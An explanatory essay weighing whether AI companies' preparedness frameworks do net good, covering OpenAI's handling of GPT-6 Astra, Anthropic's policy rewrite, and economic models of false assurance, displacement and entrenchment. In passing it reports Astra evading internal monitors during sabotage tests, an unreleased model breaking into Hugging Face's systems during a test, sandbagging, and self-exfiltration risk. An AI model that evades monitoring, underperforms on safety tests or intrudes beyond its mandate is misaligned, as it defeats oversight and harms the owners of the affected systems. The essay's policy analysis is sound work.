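# Do AI companies' preparedness frameworks do more good than harm? The case for them, and the objections about false assurance and protected incumbents

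## What a preparedness framework is, and what "net-positive" compares it with

A preparedness framework is a policy that an AI company publishes about the dangers of its own models. In it, the company names the abilities that could let a model do severe harm or help someone do it, explains how it will test new models for those abilities, and promises safeguards if the tests find them. Most of these promises are conditional. For example, if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company will not release it without protections against that use. People who work on AI policy call this an if-then commitment, and they call the level of ability that triggers it a capability threshold.

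The companies are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use different names for the document. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies began writing these documents in 2023, when no law required them to, and people have argued ever since about whether the practice does more good than harm.

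### One model's way through OpenAI's framework

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because it was the first model the company placed at the top level of its scale. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applied to it.

OpenAI decides which abilities to watch before there is a model to test. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability becomes a "tracked category" if OpenAI can describe a plausible way it could lead to harm on that scale and can measure how close a model is. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories meet these conditions, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

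| Tracked category | High | Critical | GPT-6 Astra's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic training real help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without a human | High |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or carries out a novel attack given only a broad goal | Critical |
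| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research | Below High |

OpenAI also studies some abilities without setting thresholds for them, such as sandbagging, where a model does worse on a safety test than it could. Persuasion was a tracked category in 2023, but OpenAI removed it in the 2025 revision.

For a model at High, OpenAI must have strong security during development, and in the biological and cyber categories it must also have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. When OpenAI published version 2, it had not yet written a Critical standard, and it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

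OpenAI runs automated tests on every model within the framework's scope. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive" involving human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside firms. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI corrects for this, and the correction can determine the result. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, Astra scores 63% on a 60-question test of hands-on biological know-how, well below the 80% threshold, but 90% if refusals count as correct answers. Scored that way, Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

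The cyber rating took more work. Astra got full marks on a public test of building attacks from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Its training data may have included some of those flaws, so OpenAI made a second test from flaws disclosed too recently for that. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. OpenAI's security experts then had it attack a widely used browser in a laboratory, without hints. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but on a build that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. In tests by the outside firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

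OpenAI nevertheless rated the model Critical. Under version 2, the company weighs all the evidence rather than using a formula to turn scores into a rating, so someone else with the same results might have rated the model High.

The test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for further investigation. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how to respond if a threshold is crossed. In it, OpenAI's staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one with protections, record how well the protections worked in tests, and assess the remaining risk.

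OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two risks that Astra's safeguards had to address. A malicious user could use the model to attack a target, or the model could attack something without being asked. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of such requests on the company's own cyber tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. To guard against unprompted attacks, it set up monitoring that covers the model's written reasoning as well as its actions and can stop a task. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Under version 2, safeguards pass if they "sufficiently minimize"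 the risk, but the framework sets no numerical threshold.

The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group. Above leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Nobody outside the company has a vote. OpenAI commits to using outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable ones are available. It publishes its ratings, the reasons for its decision and, for ratings of High or above, an account of the safeguards, redacted where it sees a need. For Astra, leadership found the safeguards sufficient.

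Version 2 also has a competitor clause, a provision that lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model without comparable ones. OpenAI may use it only after rigorously confirming that a rival has done so. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

All this took about four weeks in Astra's case. OpenAI gave the first public notice on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it released the model. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had expected to update the document before any of its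 models reached the Critical threshold, but no update had appeared when Astra came out. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI requires of a Critical model therefore has to look in blog posts and the system card.

Version 2 still seems to be in force in December 2026. In August, shortly after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI put it more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it planned to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and for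 release. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a way to codify safety documents for training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, has the same three categories and two levels as before, though GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

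### How Anthropic's policy works now

Early versions of Anthropic's RSP followed the same if-then plan. They grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that passed certain capability thresholds had to move from ASL-2 to the stricter ASL-3, which required better protection against theft and misuse. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and removed its commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind.

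Unlike earlier versions, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plans apply regardless of what its rivals do. The recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks adequate safety would require if every frontier developer took part, and the company does not commit to meeting them alone.

Anthropic publishes two kinds of document alongside the plans. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that readers can check against later results. Anthropic (2026) reported in its policy's change log in April that it had met two of them: launching some ambitious research projects, and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is a fairly easy goal to meet, and Anthropic has since replaced it with more detailed ones. The other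 document is the Risk Report, which periodically estimates the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models together, whereas OpenAI's reports centre on a particular release. Since late April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose part of its board, has had the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

The new policy keeps capability thresholds, and Anthropic has had the same trouble with them as OpenAI. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and more subjective than it would like. In April it had to clarify a definition in the same area. By the start of July 2026, Anthropic had amended the policy three times in about three months, most recently with version 3.3,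 which took effect on 26 May. Anthropic can make such changes on its own authority, as OpenAI can with its framework.

### Where the frameworks came from

The idea took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. ARC Evals advised Anthropic, which published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, and a week later ARC Evals published its own explanation of what such a policy should contain. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of the Preparedness Framework. The companies later borrowed from each other. OpenAI took its pair of reports from a later version of Anthropic's policy, and drew on Meta's framework for the conditions that a tracked category must meet.

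At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Shortly before Paris, OpenAI (2025) cited the Preparedness Framework in describing how it was keeping its promises, but some signatories missed the deadline. METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. Publishing one has since become less voluntary, because laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have a framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate document to show how its practices fit those laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

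### Net-positive compared with what

A report by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, applies the term "net-positive" to these frameworks. Whether a framework does more good than harm depends on what would have happened without it, which the term leaves unstated. People have at least three baselines in mind.

The lowest baseline is no policy at all. This compares OpenAI's framework with an OpenAI that tests Astra however it likes and publishes whatever it likes. The framework may well be better than that, but nobody observed the alternative. A company without a framework would still have had lawyers, customers and a reputation, and it might have held Astra back for some weeks anyway, so the framework should be credited only with the difference it made.

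Someone else may compare the framework with a better policy, such as one in which outsiders assign the rating or the Critical safeguards are written before a Critical model exists. Version 2 is worse than that policy, but whether this counts against having published it depends on whether OpenAI would ever have adopted the better one. If not, the comparison is useful for finding faults but not for deciding whether the world would be better off without the document.

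Binding law is the hardest baseline to define. A law could give a regulator the power to inspect and punish companies, which a company's voluntary framework cannot, so a framework could be better than nothing and still leave the public worse off than a law would have. The fair comparison is with the law a legislature would actually have passed, taking into account when it would have passed and how it would have been enforced. It also matters whether the framework made that law more or less likely. The two need not be alternatives, since a legislature can make frameworks compulsory.

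Critics have three main objections. The first, false assurance, is that a framework may raise people's confidence in a company's safety more than it improves that safety. The second, displacement, is that voluntary promises may make the problem look dealt with, and so weaken, delay or prevent a law. The third, entrenchment, is that safety requirements that only large firms can afford may protect them from competition.

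These objections depend on different baselines. Displacement is a loss only compared with a law that might have passed. False assurance can count against a framework even when the alternative is no policy, because people without one at least know that nobody has promised them anything. Entrenchment depends mostly on how customers and legislators later use the frameworks, because a start-up can ignore a voluntary document without penalty until somebody makes it a condition of doing business.

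## The reasoning on each side, with simple models

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* judged the frameworks "net-positive" in early 2024, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones. The Federation listed nine things a good framework should have and said that no existing framework had most of them. It still wanted other frontier developers to consider writing one, because the first two "meaningfully improve on the status quo", which meant having no policy at all.

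The Federation reasoned in part that the companies had made promises that could cost them money. Anthropic had promised to pause if its AI models became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models trained to bring out dangerous abilities, and to add safeguards as soon as risk rose in any one category. The Federation called these promises "costly signals" that the companies were serious.

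But a company gives up very little when it promises to pause. It would give up much more later, if a dangerous AI model is ready before the safeguards are, and by then it can rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the first RSP, thought the delay was an advantage. He argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that companies and governments give up value they might have later much more readily than value they have now. That is probably true, but it also means that adopting a framework is weak evidence of what a company will do when the promise requires it to pause.

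The Federation found the frameworks too vague. Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3, for example, depended on whether an AI model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. Reasonable people could disagree about what that means, and a company facing expensive safeguards has a reason to interpret it in its own favor. The Federation also thought the safeguards were not cautious enough. OpenAI's top risk level in 2023 included AI models that could copy themselves out of the company's systems despite its security, and OpenAI planned to add safeguards until the risk came down. A model that can escape can leave those safeguards behind, so the Federation would rather companies never trained a model that came close to being able to escape.

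A company could fix those faults in its next version, but not the Federation's other complaint, that a framework covers only one company. As with climate change, some of the harm may come from the combined actions of many companies, and only a government can make all of them comply.

### How a framework could reduce risk

Anthropic has described four ways in which it hoped the first RSP would help. It calls them its theory of change.

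The most direct argument for the frameworks is that they act as what Anthropic calls an "internal forcing function". If a company cannot launch a product until a safeguard exists, it will probably put more people to work on the safeguard. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre that ARC Evals grew out of, made much the same argument in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He said that Anthropic's policy created urgency around important protections and made a pause more likely if they were late. For this to work, the company has to notice when an AI model crosses a threshold, and it has to keep to the rule even when that delays a valuable launch. The safeguard must also be one that the company would not have built anyway. A company that sells to banks, for instance, would want good protection against theft with or without a framework.

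Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) how he thinks this happens. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

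This is a believable account of how ideas spread between companies that hire from the same small group of people, but it is one executive's memory of hiring for his own company. For the race to improve safety, job candidates and customers have to be able to tell a strong framework from a weak one that looks similar. Otherwise a rival can win them back by copying the document without doing the work. Amodei also admits that the leading company has the most influence on its rivals, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The better safeguards therefore have to be worth more than the preparation time lost.

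*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this kind of competition as a mathematical game in which two teams race to build an AI system. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The team that finishes first wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that skips precautions may have a disaster and lose everything it has won.

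Suppose a team that skips precautions works *s* times as fast as one that takes them. When the prize is much larger than the other gains and costs, two teams do better overall by being careful if the chance of a disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, so teams that copy whichever approach has done best keep skipping precautions until the chance of a disaster reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*). In the paper's examples, *s* is 1.5, which makes the two limits 33% and 78%. Between those limits, teams skip precautions even though both would do better if they both took them.

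Han and colleagues then let the teams promise to be careful before the race starts. The promise binds only if both teams make it, and a team that refuses isn't punished for taking risks. A team that promises and then cheats is slowed down, either by the other team, which loses some of its own speed in the process, or by an outside body such as the European Union. In the game, these promises lead to more safety than punishment alone in the range between the two limits. They also avoid a problem with punishing all risk-taking, which holds teams back even when the danger is small and speed is worth having.

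This result seems to support voluntary frameworks only if breaking them carries a penalty, as breaking a promise does in the game. A company that breaks its own framework may lose staff, customers or its reputation, but whether that is enough to deter it depends on whether anyone would find out. In the game, everyone can see who cheated. The game also counts only the teams' own gains and losses. In a real AI catastrophe, most of the victims would be people outside the companies, so precautions would be worth taking at a far lower risk than 33%.

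The game does make it look more reasonable for real frameworks to tie some safeguards to what rivals do. In the game, teams that are willing to promise precautions also skip them if the other side refuses. OpenAI's competitor clause has a similar logic, and so does Anthropic's decision to recommend some safeguards to the whole industry without promising to adopt them alone. But a refusal is obvious in the game, while OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable.

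Anthropic's other two hopes concerned people outside the company. It hoped that capability thresholds would help everyone agree about the risks. If an AI model could help with the whole process of making a biological weapon, Anthropic would add its own safeguards and use the test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. Persuading them requires results clear enough to convince people who would rather not believe them. GPT-6 Astra's cyber results, by contrast, left room for disagreement about its rating.

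Anthropic expected that some later safeguards, such as protecting an AI model against misuse by governments, would be too hard for one company. It hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help. This part of the plan therefore depended on governments acting about as fast as the technology advanced. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its policy had improved its own safeguards and encouraged other companies to write similar policies, but had done much less to bring about agreement on the risks or joint action.

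Christiano guessed that a very good policy, put into practice effectively, might cut the risk of an AI catastrophe tenfold. He expected that clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead companies either to manage the danger or to stop. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of his post called the tenfold figure "wild", because the outcome depends largely on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. If it is very hard, a framework helps mainly by making companies stop, and if it is easy, they may have been fine without one. Christiano did not give a figure for Anthropic's actual policy, which he described as a significant step with a long way still to go.

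### What publication tells an outsider

Most people outside an AI company see little more than its preparedness framework, so they have to decide how much having one should raise their trust in the company. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose there are 200 AI companies, 100 careful and 100 careless. Someone who knows nothing else about a company should think there is a 50% chance that it is careful. Now suppose that 95 of the careful companies publish a framework, and so do 80 of the careless ones, because writing one takes fairly little effort and makes a good impression. Of the 175 companies with frameworks, 95 are careful, or 54%, so learning that a company has published one should barely change an outsider's estimate.

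Suppose instead that outside experts inspect all 200 companies, and that 90 of the careful ones and only 20 of the careless ones pass. Of the 110 that pass, 90 are careful, which is 82%. An outsider learns much more from the inspection because careless companies find it much harder to pass. False assurance occurs when people treat a published framework as if it were a passed inspection. They put the chance that a company is careful at 82% when they should put it at 54%, and this can happen even if every sentence in the framework is true.

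The same numbers also partly support frameworks. Of the 25 companies that did not publish, 5 are careful, so a company without a framework has a 20% chance of being careful. Frameworks might also change companies, as Anthropic hoped. If writing one turned 8 of the 80 careless publishers into careful companies, 103 of the 175 publishers would be careful, and an outsider would be right to raise their trust from 50% to 59%.

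If the law requires all 200 companies to publish frameworks, outsiders can no longer use publication to tell which companies are careful. They have to look at what each company promised and whether it kept those promises. Precise promises would help, because a careless company would find them harder to make. This is another reason to care about the vagueness that the Federation complained of.

Some critics think the contents give false assurance too. Their objection comes from risk management, the standard practice in industries such as nuclear power. People who build dangerous things normally start by setting a limit on acceptable risk, expressed as the chance of a certain amount of harm. US nuclear regulators, for example, want a reactor's design to keep the chance of core damage below about one in 10,000 a year. The builders then look for everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely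 and how bad each failure would be, and add protections until the risk is below the limit.

Preparedness frameworks skip the first step, which is to say how much danger is acceptable once the safeguards are in place. The Federation noted in 2024 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly said how much risk it was willing to accept. A company that calls a disaster "unlikely" without giving a number could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If the disaster then happens, nobody can tell whether the company managed the risk badly or was just unlucky.

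The critics also dislike the name "responsible scaling policy". Scaling means training larger and more capable AI models, so the name suggests, before the company has run any tests, that it will keep scaling and that doing so is responsible. The Federation preferred OpenAI's term, "preparedness framework", partly because "responsible scaling" takes the scaling for granted.

In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer made a more detailed version of this argument in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. All three were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned for many years about the dangers of advanced AI, but they were speaking for themselves. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. People in a minefield should avoid the mines they can detect and get better at detecting mines, but they also need a way to avoid the mines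 they cannot yet detect. In five companies' frameworks, they found a fair amount about known risks but almost nothing about undetected ones.

Collman and colleagues' main technical point is that a test shows the least an AI model can do, while companies often write as if it showed the most. A model that passes a test of a dangerous ability has that ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out or the model may have hidden it. They illustrate this by adding missing words to the companies' sentences. For instance, they change Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for its current models to say that Anthropic *believed* they were. They also say that none of the frameworks properly allowed for tests that miss a danger.

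They found a sharper problem in Anthropic's policy of the time. Anthropic said it did not yet understand very persuasive AI well enough to make commitments about it, yet it also intended to make a "compelling case" that it was not overlooking any substantial source of risk. They argue that a company can leave out a danger if it has good reason to think the danger is small, but not because it does not understand it.

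These critics think that building superintelligence with today's knowledge would most likely end in disaster. Their argument about tests does not depend on that view, and they say so. OpenAI has since replaced the framework they examined, and Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports. But version 2 of OpenAI's framework still sets no numerical limit, so their central complaint applies to it too.

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) treats a safety level as a measurement, like the score a court uses to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a company infers it from test results and other signs. Kasirzadeh asks whether the result measures the right thing, and whether different people would reach the same level. She saw reasons to doubt both in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling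 Policy (RSP). For example, several AI models might each fall below a threshold but be dangerous together. She also thought that the policy's open-ended series of levels might create "a false sense of safety", since it suggests that stronger models will always have stronger safeguards.

Supporters accept some of this criticism. Christiano agreed that the name might give people a false sense of security, and thought it fair to say that a private company that causes a 1% risk of human extinction is not being responsible. He wrote that even a tenfold reduction could leave a lot of risk. But he thought a company with a policy was significantly better than one without. A specific public policy gives people something to examine and criticise, unlike a vague promise to be safe later. For example, Collman and colleagues could not have found these gaps if the companies had published nothing.

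The Federation wanted companies to quantify their thresholds as far as possible, but warned that with so little science to go on, they might follow checklists that soon go out of date instead of using their judgement. Collman and colleagues answer that a company should give a number even if it is a guess, and say how uncertain it is. Their answer seems better for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because a company can choose that level and state it before it knows how to measure the risk.

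The supporters' replies may not reach outsiders. Christiano's warnings are in a blog post for people who already follow AI safety, while a legislator may see only a company's document, or a summary of it, and come away with too good an impression. People may also hear about the benefits of a very good framework and credit them to the ones companies actually have. A plain statement in each framework that it is voluntary and probably not sufficient would be easy to add and would help with both problems. These risks don't prove that outsiders trust companies too much, because that depends on how people react to the documents.

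### Whether a framework makes a law more or less likely

The people who promoted frameworks in 2023 did not present them as a replacement for law. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described them as a first step that companies could take by themselves, and METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Christiano wrote that if he thought frameworks would make regulation harder, he "would have significant reservations" about them. He expected them to make it easier, because they show lawmakers what companies can do, give lawmakers something to improve on, and make serious precautions seem normal. He added that he was not a policy expert, but that people who knew more seemed to agree.

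Hubinger described in more detail how this could go well, though he did not present it as a forecast. Companies make if-then commitments to pause, and governments see the commitments working and make them compulsory. Later, when AI models might be able to take control from people, the law requires a company to show that it understands how its model works before going further. Hubinger thought that starting with companies would help because governments know what to do when 80% of an industry has accepted a standard and the other 20% is ignoring it.

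Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supported frameworks for a different reason. He would have liked the whole world to pause AI development at once, but he knew that most people would not agree. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) argued that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that companies should pause under certain conditions, and that this could build wider support for a law. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

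A second example shows when these hopes would justify a framework. Suppose a law would reduce the harm from AI by 60 units and has a 50% chance of passing without frameworks, so the expected reduction is 30 units. Suppose also that frameworks reduce harm by 20 units if no law passes, and add nothing if one does. Whether frameworks are worth having then depends on how they affect the law's chance of passing.

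| Situation | Chance of a law | Expected reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|
| No frameworks | 50% | 30 |
| Frameworks make a law more likely | 60% | 44 |
| Frameworks do not affect the law | 50% | 40 |
| Frameworks make a law half as likely | 25% | 30 |
| Frameworks nearly prevent a law | 10% | 24 |

If *q* is the chance of a law when frameworks exist, the expected reduction is 60*q* + 20(1 − *q*), which equals 30 when *q* is 25%. Frameworks therefore do harm on balance only if they lower the chance of a law from 50% to below 25%, which would be a large political effect for a few company documents.

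The result depends heavily on how much the frameworks reduce harm. If they reduce it by only 5 units, they become a net loss once the chance of a law falls below about 45%, which could happen if just a few legislators thought the problem was under control. The result also depends on how likely a law was without the frameworks. If the chance was below one in three, the expected reduction in harm from a law was less than 20 units, so the original frameworks would be worth having even if they prevented the law completely. Someone who thinks that legislators would have done nothing therefore has little reason to worry about displacement.

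Frameworks could also weaken a law without making it less likely to pass. If its chance of passing stays at 50%, frameworks do more harm than good when they weaken it so much that it would reduce harm by less than 40 units instead of 60.

Economists had studied both possibilities before anyone applied them to AI. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who have to spend money and effort to get a law passed. Companies can stop them by voluntarily cleaning up just enough that a political fight is no longer worth the trouble. The paper also found that companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by how many people belonged to conservation groups.

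In this kind of model, voluntary action that displaces a law may do consumers no harm, because they choose not to fight for the law after judging that it would add too little to the protection they already have. But if they overestimate that protection, they may give up a law that would have been well worth fighting for. Concern about displacement is therefore also a reason for concern about false assurance.

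The data on chemicals also suggest that companies make their best voluntary efforts when a law is a real threat. If a framework made a law seem unnecessary, the company would be under less pressure to follow the framework.

*Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models how a company's early commitment can lead to weaker regulation. Two companies compete, and a regulator plans to set a minimum quality standard. If the company with the better product can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a lower standard than it otherwise would, and society is worse off. A frontier developer that publishes a framework while legislators are still working on a bill is in a similar position, although the model assumes a binding commitment, and a company that can rewrite its framework at any time has not made one.

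Karnofsky considered the risk that governments would copy frameworks into law and stop there. He argued that if the public strongly wanted stricter rules, politicians would treat the companies' commitments as a minimum. If the public did not, it would be good for the industry's own standards to include at least some conditions for pausing. This argument is sensible as long as frameworks do not affect what the public wants. The displacement objection is that frameworks reduce demand for stricter rules by making people less worried, and Karnofsky's two cases leave out that effect.

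A weak first law based on company frameworks can be a useful start if legislators return to AI every year or two, but if AI becomes very dangerous within a few years, that law may be the only one in force when it matters. In early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post wrote that Hubinger's plan looked worse than before. The commenter saw no likely way for 80% of companies to have reasonable policies in time, and doubted that lasting regulation of US companies would come soon enough even if they did. They still thought voluntary policies were useful if a company was open about when it would go ahead without being able to reach a reasonable level of safety.

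### Why a large company might welcome strict rules

Frameworks could also give large companies an advantage over small ones. As a third example, suppose that testing AI models, securing them and writing the reports costs $20 million a year, whatever the size of the company. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, this is 0.1% of revenue. For a company with $100 million, it is 20%, which could exceed its profit. The real costs may be higher or lower and are unlikely to be the same for everyone, but any cost that does not shrink in proportion to revenue will take up a larger share of a small company's revenue.

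Comparing costs with revenue can exaggerate the difference. AI start-ups often have little revenue but a lot of investors' money, and for a start-up that had raised $2 billion, the $20 million would be 1% of its funds. Legislators can also exempt small companies or ask less of them. The Federation thought that only developers of the very largest AI models should have a framework, and suggested a threshold for computing used in training that only a few companies were near in 2024. But a small company might one day train a dangerous model and still be exempt.

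Economists call the general idea "raising rivals' costs", after a 1983 paper by Salop and Scheffman. A company can profit from something that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs by more. According to Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Salop and Scheffman mentioned regulation as one way to do this.

Denicolò's own model shows how a company might use voluntary good behaviour to get such a rule. Two companies can each use a cheap, dirty technology or a clean one that may cost more. One of them, the leader, is better at using the clean technology. The government would require the clean technology if it knew the cost was low, but it doesn't know the cost. The leader therefore adopts the technology voluntarily. The government concludes that the technology is affordable and makes everyone use it, which hurts the rival.

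In one of his numerical examples, the clean technology turns out to cost the leader nothing extra. His formulas imply that the leader's profit rises by 56% once the rule takes effect, while the rival's falls by 75%. The rule still benefits society, because the benefit of cleaner production is greater than the cost.

If the technology is expensive, the rule would do more harm than good. But the leader would still gain 27% from the rule, because the rival would lose 86%, so the leader has a reason to bluff by adopting the technology anyway. Bluffing costs the leader 44% of its profit while it is the only one using the clean technology, so it is worthwhile only if the leader values the time under the rule at more than about 1.65 times the time before it. In that case the leader will sometimes bluff, and the government, which cannot tell whether the technology is expensive, may impose a harmful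 rule.

Another version of the model is closer to what critics of AI regulation fear. One company has the market to itself, and a second, equally good at using the clean technology, is considering whether to enter at a cost of 0.10 in the model's units. Without a rule, the newcomer would earn 0.111 and would enter. With a rule, it would earn at most 0.085, so it stays out. The established company also has to pay for the clean technology, but it keeps the whole market and earns 72% more than it would have earned by sharing it. It gains this advantage even if it is no better at safety than its rival, because it has already paid the cost of entry and its rival has not.

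Denicolò gives two examples from real industries. In the 1980s the oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol and later supported strict Californian rules that the industry's association opposed. According to a study he cites, the industry became more concentrated afterwards. DuPont left an alliance of companies that made CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits on them. It held patents on the substitutes and gained a good deal of market power. The companies' motives don't show that either rule was bad, and limiting CFCs protected the ozone layer even though DuPont benefited.

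Denicolò says his model holds only under restrictive conditions. AI may meet some of them, since governments know less than frontier developers about what safeguards cost, and a company that already has a large safety team could gain if every company needed one. His model also suggests that a company that publishes a framework to prevent a law would oppose the law if it were proposed, while a company that wants to raise its rivals' costs would support it. A company that is simply worried about safety would also support it, so support is harder to interpret than opposition.

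The worst versions of displacement and entrenchment are unlikely to both be true. If frameworks prevent a law, small companies avoid the cost of complying with it, although large customers might still ask them for a framework. If legislators turn frameworks into a strict law, small companies may suffer, but the frameworks haven't deprived the public of a law. Both objections could be partly right if the result is a law that requires a lot of paperwork but not much safety. Large companies could easily afford to comply, small ones would struggle, and the public would benefit little.

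## Outside assessments: scores for the documents and reviews of compliance

Several organisations outside the AI companies have tried to assess the preparedness frameworks. Some grade the text, which anyone can read. Others examine what a company does, which they can do only if the company gives them access.

### Grades for the text

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) marked twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered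 most.

Each company received a score on each criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention the subject to 100% if the researchers could hardly imagine it done better. Each of the 780 scores came with a written explanation and quotations from the framework. A company earned less for writing that it "may consider" a step than for promising to take it. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups of criteria, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

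Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, came last with 8%.

| Group of criteria | Best company | Median | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
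| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

For the last column, the researchers took the highest score any company got on each criterion and added these scores up with the usual weights. A company that copied all its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

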